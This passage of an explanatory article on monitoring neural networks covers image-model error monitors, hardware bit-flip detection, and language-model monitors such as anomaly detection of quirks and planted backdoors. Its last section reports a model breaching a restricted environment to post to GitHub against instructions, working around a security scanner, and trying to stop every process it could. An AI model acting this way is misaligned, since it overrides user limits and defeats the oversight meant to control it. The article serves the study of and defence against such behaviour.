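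A single unusual training example can have the opposite effect and make a box too large. Guérin and colleagues found that a network misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but that these were often outliers. Across their 54 tests, leaving such images out when building the boxes raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision.

Wu and colleagues use the misclassified images instead of discarding them. They draw one set of boxes around correct decisions and another around wrong ones. The monitor accepts an input that falls only in a "correct" box, marks it as uncertain if it also falls in a "wrong" box, and rejects everything else. But an accurate network makes few training errors, so the boxes for wrong decisions, like models of rare faults, must be built from few examples. With ten classes, 127 errors average about 13 per class.

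*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) combines both kinds of monitor. It groups training examples with identical on-off patterns, merges the groups into 30 clusters by Hamming distance, and draws a box around each cluster.

### Faults in the memory that holds the network

Hardware faults can also affect a network. Its weights and intermediate values are stored in memory, where a single bit can flip. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 changes the value to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the last bit changes it by less than a ten-millionth.

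Most flips are therefore harmless. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, injected random flips into image networks and found that typically only 1% to 3% changed the result without any visible sign of failure. Their monitor detects these silent errors, along with errors from noise, blur and low contrast in the image:

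1. In each monitored layer, add up the values in every feature map, the grid of numbers that one filter produces.
2. Sort the sums and record eleven quantiles: the minimum, the maximum and the nine values that divide the sums between them into tenths.
3. Compare each quantile with its range on fault-free images.
4. Pass the results to a decision tree, which reports the type of fault.

In step 3, a quantile equal to its fault-free maximum becomes 0.5, and one far outside the fault-free range approaches 1. If the maximum was 100 and the new value is 300, the result is 0.98.

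The quantiles help separate the two sources of error. A bit flip typically makes a few values enormous, so mainly the top quantile moves at first. Noise in the image shifts many values slightly, so several quantiles move a little. Two to four quantiles from two or three layers were enough to keep at least 95% of the monitor's performance. This reduced monitor added 0.3% to 1.6% to the running time of object detectors, but it added 54% on one small classifier.

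The full monitor had a precision of about 96% or more and found at least 98% of the silent errors. However, the data contained about two faulty cases for every fault-free one, so a precision of 96% corresponds to a false alarm on about 8% of fault-free images. If one image in 10,000 had a fault, only about one alarm in 800 would be true.

The decision tree also learned from examples of the fault types in the test, so its results don't show how it would respond to a new kind of corruption.

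### Monitors that share the network's blind spots

All these internal monitors depend on the features the network has learned. If a familiar input and a novel one produce identical features, any score computed from those features will also be identical, and better calibration or more computing power can't separate the two inputs.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, for example, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The training task didn't require features that separate cats from dogs, and the features of the two overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis score distinguished dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

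They also estimated how much of this problem any monitor could avoid. For several networks trained on ImageNet, they fitted a linear classifier to the features of both known and novel images, then tested it on other images from the same collections. A real monitor can't be trained this way, because nobody has examples of the novel inputs beforehand. Even so, the classifier couldn't fully separate the two groups on difficult collections. With a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the remaining error (one minus the AUROC) was still over 5%.

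Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong. A nonlinear classifier might find differences in the features that a linear one misses, but it would need examples of the novel inputs, which the monitor doesn't have.

Detectors fail to use much of the evidence of novelty that the features do contain. Keeping only the combinations of features that best revealed a particular set of novel images raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. The best combinations for one set made detection worse for others, so engineers can't choose them before they know what the novel inputs look like.

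Combining two scores from the same network doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Adding the Mahalanobis score to MSP helped on some collections but gave no clear advantage on others.

Good generalisation also conflicts with easy monitoring. Designers want a network to give the same answer when an image is darker or slightly shifted, but its output then shows fewer signs of the change. Outlier exposure can reduce this consistency. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, it improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by over 10%.

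To avoid these blind spots, a monitor needs evidence from outside the network's features, as with the cross-checks on the pump. That evidence also has to respond to the change the monitor is meant to detect. Image brightness, for example, doesn't distinguish cats from dogs.

### A baseline that moves with every retraining

Retraining a network can change what every one of its internal values means. Maintenance on a pump changes less, because a new bearing does the same job as the old one even if the healthy pump then vibrates differently.

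If two neurons in a layer swap places, along with all their connections, the network gives the same outputs as before, but the monitor's stored patterns and boxes now refer to the wrong neurons. Retraining from a new random start changes far more than this, so engineers have to rebuild the monitor, as they do after adding a new class.

Replacing the network also changes which errors the monitor must detect. Guérin and colleagues point out that a different network will probably have a different scope, and therefore a different ideal monitor. If the old and new networks each misclassify 3% of inputs and their errors are independent, the new network will misclassify only 3% of the inputs that the old one got wrong. In practice, networks trained on similar data share many more errors than that, but a list of the old network's errors is still not a valid test set for the new version.

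Teams should archive the inputs and their correct labels, not just the monitor's decisions. They can then run each new version of the model on the archive and find its errors in one pass. A novelty detector that reads only the raw input doesn't need rebuilding if the training data stay the same. But retraining usually adds data, so some inputs that were novel for the last version may no longer be novel.

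### Three monitors on a landing approach

Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on the runway network:

- **Operating conditions:** a set of fixed rules checks the aircraft's position and attitude. The distance to the runway must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, for example, and the roll angle at most 10 degrees to either side.
- **Novelty:** the monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
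- **Model error:** a box monitor checks the network's internal values for each runway it detects. The boxes contain values from correct detections only.

The first two can run before the network processes an image, while the last needs the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues trained the network on synthetic images and removed about a third of the original training set because those images showed the runway from an aircraft outside the permitted conditions. They then tested the system on 2,212 synthetic images of other runways. They counted an output as wrong if the network missed the runway, marked it inaccurately or reported an extra one.

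The table converts their results into shares of wrong and correct outputs:

| Monitor | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model error | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Of the three monitors Dario and colleagues describe, only the model-error monitor rejected wrong outputs much more often than correct ones. Rejecting 20% of images at random would catch about 20% of the errors, and the monitors of operating conditions and novelty were barely better than random rejection on these images. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since together they catch nearly half of all errors. However, adding the other two to the model-error monitor lowered the error rate among accepted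 images by just 0.4 percentage points, while the share of rejected images rose from 11% to 41%.

Besides catching errors, the operating-conditions monitor keeps the system within the limits engineers designed it for. Engineers can also verify the monitor's rules directly.

The results changed when the researchers corrupted the images. The table shows the middle of three severity levels:

| Corruption | Outputs that were wrong | Novelty monitor: wrong caught, correct rejected | Model-error monitor: wrong caught, correct rejected |
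|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 45% | 99%, 98% | 28%, 16% |
| Defocus blur | 42% | 100%, 100% | 22%, 20% |
| Fog | 26% | 76%, 79% | 22%, 12% |
| Frosted blur | 39% | 16%, 22% | 16%, 18% |
| Gaussian noise | 60% | 100%, 100% | 6%, 37% |

The novelty monitor detected most of the corruptions but didn't identify which outputs were wrong. In fog, it rejected correct outputs slightly more often than wrong ones. With frosted blur, it rejected about 19% of images, the same share as without corruption, so its four image properties apparently didn't capture the change. The operating-conditions monitor couldn't detect any of the corruptions, because the aircraft's position and attitude stayed the same.

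On noisy images, the model-error monitor caught only 6% of the wrong outputs and rejected 37% of the correct ones. This is probably because it checks only runways that the network has detected. If noise keeps the network from finding any runway, the monitor has no internal values to compare with the boxes and misses the error.

A monitor that depends on the network's features can stop working on the same images that make the network fail. This is the strongest practical argument for detecting novelty even when the goal is to catch errors. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting clearly unusual images first and using the model-error monitor on the rest. They accept a high rejection rate on corrupted images if such images are rare. On ordinary images, however, they conclude that the monitors still reject too many correct outputs to be used in safety-critical systems.

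## Monitoring language models and agents

The runway network has one task and a narrow range of outputs, whereas people use the same language model to summarise reports, write software and ask about their health. A language model continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Many novelty scores assume a classifier, but *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that language models typically have no output layer for classes. Their logits are only for next tokens, and a low top probability often just means that a sentence could continue in several good ways.

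New wording is a poor sign of trouble. Two people who want the same recipe will seldom type the same sentence, so nearly every prompt is worded differently, but few are new kinds of request. The faults that matter are behaviours, such as giving dangerous instructions or ignoring a limit the user has set, and they can be extremely rare. If a behaviour occurs once in a million uses, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of revealing it, but a service that answers ten million prompts a day will produce it about ten times daily.

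### Comparing prompts with typical ones

One approach is to learn what acceptable prompts look like and flag everything else. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, present a monitor of this kind called T3. They trained it on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones:

1. Three networks each convert a prompt into an embedding, a vector that is close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings.
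2. For each network, software calculates four measures of how closely the prompt's surroundings match those of safe prompts. One measure, for example, is whether the prompt is at least as close to some safe prompt as that prompt's k-th nearest safe neighbour.
3. A one-class support vector machine, fitted to these twelve numbers for safe prompts, gives the novelty score.

The table shows the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful texts. PolyGuard and LlamaGuard 3 are safety classifiers trained to recognise known kinds of harm.

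| Harmful texts | T3 | PolyGuard | LlamaGuard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 2% | 53% | 70% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17% | 54% | 82% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 17% | 67% | 75% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 45% | 72% | 67% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 59% | 65% | 36% |
| MaliciousInstruct (harmful requests) | 68% | 78% | 93% |

T3 does best on the tweets, but that comparison is easier because the safe prompts came from collections of instructions for AI assistants, so T3 could separate the two groups partly by recognising tweets. Its false alarm rate is much higher on most of the harmful requests, which are also written as instructions. Its AUROC of over 99% on harmful programming requests has a similar problem, because the test didn't measure how often T3 would flag harmless questions about code.

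Two of the four measures also depend on the other prompts in the batch, so the results could change when harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, only about one alarm in 210 would be true, even at a false alarm rate of 2%.

### Distances inside the model

Engineers who can read the model's activations can use them to compute a distance score. For a language model, "out-of-distribution" usually means different from the text expected in use, because the training data may already include text similar to an unexpected input.

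In *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026), much of one activation score's apparent success probably came from differences in text length. The score separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 91.9%, but only 53.0% when the messages were of similar length. On prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, its AUROC fell from 83.6% to 45.5%.

Another score ranked some groups backwards. Saghir summarised how activations change from layer to layer in nine features, then measured the Mahalanobis distance from normal examples. On length-matched hate speech, the AUROC was 44.4%, so hateful texts tended to look less unusual than normal ones. The features still contained useful information, because a linear classifier trained on them with labelled examples reached 64.4%.

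The cause lies in how distance combines position and spread. For any group of inputs,

mean squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + spread around that centre.

Suppose normal texts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on one feature, while hateful texts have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean squared distance from the normal centre is 1 for normal texts and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for hateful ones. If both groups follow bell curves, the AUROC is about 40%. Saghir found this pattern in the real data, where the hateful texts were centred farther away but grouped more tightly.

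Engineers can't simply reverse the score, because the original direction worked well on spam and on the safety-bypassing prompts, with AUROCs of about 85% after length matching. They would need labelled examples to know which direction to use for each kind of text. Saghir tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

### Unusual processing behind an ordinary answer

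A language model's answer can look normal even when the model produced it in an unusual way. Mechanistic anomaly detection compares the model's internal processing with its processing on trusted examples and flags the output if they differ.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on two models they had trained to have a known quirk. The models answered correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names such as Alice, and followed a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 other names such as Bob. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the output alone doesn't reveal which rule the model used. The main detectors were trained on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested on hard questions with names absent from the training data.

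The table gives the average AUROC over all detectors for four of the subjects.

| Questions about | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86% | 93% |
| Squaring | 96% | 97% |
| City populations | 91% | 49% |
| Sentiment of a text | 49% | 53% |

Detection worked on arithmetic but often failed elsewhere. An earlier version of the test used only one name for each kind of behaviour. Most of its results on Mistral were better, probably because the detectors had learned to recognise the name Alice instead of the processing behind the answer.

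EleutherAI, which did much of this work, called the Llama results discouraging. Llama's quirks were weaker than Mistral's, which explains some of the failures, but they were still unmistakable on subjects where detection failed. Detection depended strongly on the distance between the average activations for the two groups of names, which was smaller in Llama. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop important abnormal behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and gave the research a lower priority.

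More elaborate activation scores brought little improvement. On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance's results correlated at 0.99 with those of a score based on a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features that are seldom active. Such scores tend to miss the same anomalies, as monitors of image networks do. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance's results correlated at only 0.60 with those of a technique that estimates how much each part of the network affects the answer. But an earlier EleutherAI update had reported that combining the two kinds of evidence didn't significantly improve detection.

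Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. Their method relies on the idea that if two answers use the same internal mechanism, small changes to the network's weights should affect both in similar ways:

1. Sample many slightly altered versions of the weights.
2. With each version, measure the loss on a set of trusted examples and on the original model's answer to the new input.
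3. Calculate how strongly the loss on the new input rises and falls with the loss on each trusted example.
4. Report the input if the average correlation is low.

This was tested on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. The table shows the AUROC on a 2-billion-parameter model.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis | Best of four activation scores | Weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
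| A fixed tag | 94% | 97% | 100% |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 55% | 76% | 98% |
| A backdoor trained to leave little trace in the activations | 66% | 91% | 100% |

These results are much better than EleutherAI's, but they are for a different problem. A planted backdoor has a mechanism that ordinary answers don't need, while a fault that arises naturally may use mostly the same processing as a correct answer. However, Keenan and colleagues report that their method also separates the personas in EleutherAI's quirky models.

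The method uses a lot of compute because it requires many passes through the network, including gradient calculations. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest screening inputs with an activation monitor that uses little compute, then using their method to check the inputs it flags. This would help little with the software-engineer backdoor if the first stage used the Mahalanobis distance. Its AUROC there is 55%, so it would have to flag nearly every input to avoid missing most triggered ones.

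### Probes on unfamiliar failures

If engineers have examples of a failure, they can train a probe to detect it. A probe is a small, usually linear classifier that takes the model's activations as input. It adds little computation because the model produces the activations anyway. However, it may not work under new conditions, and may not work at all on a new kind of failure.

Results are fairly encouraging when a familiar failure occurs under new conditions. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies binding errors, in which a model mixes up which party in a prompt has which obligation. The paper's probe, trained once and then left unchanged, detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did. It kept this advantage in all six models tested when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering information changed, and in five of the six when two of these changed together.

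*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typing errors weaken probes even when they don't change the model's understanding of the request. A typo changes the activations sharply at the misspelt token, but the effect fades quickly over the tokens that follow. The paper's remedy adds a short fixed text after the user's message, in a separate copy of the model's working memory, and applies the probe there. This removed 95% of the performance loss and left a gap of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 3.7 points when the probe was trained on misspelt text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes also perform poorly on long texts and conversations of many turns.

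Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, then used it to detect a different failure, the faulty rules in the quirky version of Mistral. Its average AUROC was 64%, compared with 82% for the Mahalanobis distance, which needed no examples of failure. On Saghir's hate speech data, a classifier trained on labelled examples of the target problem did better than the distance score. These tests are too small to be conclusive, but they support using probes for failures that have already been recorded and a separate novelty score for others.

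### Grouping conversations afterwards

Engineers can also look for unlisted problems in usage logs. Anthropic's system for this, which *Clio* (2024) describes, groups similar conversations so that staff can explore them without reading each one:

1. A language model extracts short descriptions of each conversation, such as its topic or the task the user set, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software converts one kind of description into embeddings and groups them with k-means.
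3. A language model writes a summary of each group.
4. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad categories such as writing assistance to specific ones such as help with a dark comedy.

An analyst can notice an unexpected group of conversations without anyone having specified the problem in advance, then read the group's summary and decide whether it needs a new monitor. But this happens after the conversations have taken place, so it can't stop the first cases of a problem.

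Clio can also miss rare problems. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy protection, notes that the system removes groups with few conversations, for example fewer than 50, or few users. This makes individuals harder to identify, but a problem that occurs once in a million conversations would produce 50 cases only in about 50 million conversations. Those cases would also have to form their own group, and k-means tends to split a large group before it separates a small one.

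How logs are described also affects which faults can be found by grouping them. For example, if a model sometimes ignores an instruction near the end of a long document, the cases could involve contracts, recipes and school essays. Grouping by topic would scatter these cases, but grouping by how the model responded might bring them together. Analysts looking for new faults should therefore group the logs in several ways.

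### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see in a test

A small test can indicate how often a behaviour will occur in large-scale use, even if the test never produces it, as long as engineers can already define the behaviour. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so each prompt has some probability of producing the behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

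Their method is another use of extreme value theory:

1. Measure p for each test prompt, either directly from the token probabilities or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

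Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. Making the sample ten times larger has divided the exponent by 1.5, from −6 to −4, and a straight line implies that each further tenfold increase will divide it by 1.5 again. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should then have a p of about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

Risk can also build up across many prompts when no single prompt is dangerous. The probability that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability that answer i shows it. For a million prompts with p = 10⁻⁶ each, this is 63%.

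Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances, and in most tests measured the probability of a specific harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

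They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, and varied the standing instructions that gave the model its role. Estimates of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than the good one.

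*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a risk above a limit τ. If F(τ) is the share of prompts at or below the limit, that chance is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The paper tested this forecast on 7,725 prompts, 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions. It used 30% of them for estimation and the rest to represent later use. If no test prompt exceeds the limit, counting gives an estimated chance of zero, so engineers need to extrapolate as Jones and colleagues do.

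Forecasts of this kind assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. People trying to misuse a model will break that assumption by changing their prompts when the first ones fail. The method also can't discover unknown behaviours, because engineers need a rule for recognising a behaviour before they can measure p. It is best suited to deciding before release which known failures need a monitor.

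### When ordinary actions add up to something new

An agent is a language model that acts through software, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. A monitor that checks each action separately can miss harm caused by a sequence of common actions. For example, an agent might open a customer list, compress it and upload it to an outside server. Many legitimate tasks involve the same steps, but they are a fault if the user has said that customer data must not leave the company.

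Scoring whole sequences by rarity doesn't solve this, because nearly every long session is new. With 50 types of action, there are almost 10¹⁷ possible sequences of ten. Checking each action separately also lets false alarms add up over a long session, as they do when a pump monitor checks every window. If the errors are independent, keeping the chance of any false alarm in 500 actions to 5% requires a false alarm rate of about 0.01% per action.

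OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in actual use. The company gave some staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, and the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. In one case, it was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for submissions on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the restricted environment that was supposed to block outside access, then submitted its results on GitHub.

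Submitting code to GitHub is routine for a programming agent, but it was a fault here because of an earlier instruction and the steps the model took to get around a barrier. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model, which then worked around it in several steps. The model openly described its purpose in its comments and reasoning, so a monitor that read the whole session would have had clear evidence.

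OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a limit set by the user or a safety barrier. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain instructions better over long sessions.

To test the new monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were of low severity. It doesn't give a detection rate or a false alarm rate. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, which failed only because it timed out. The test also covered failures OpenAI already knew about, so it provides little evidence of how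 the monitor would handle a new kind.

OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the post. That is a short period, and OpenAI would have missed any incident that neither the monitor nor a person noticed.
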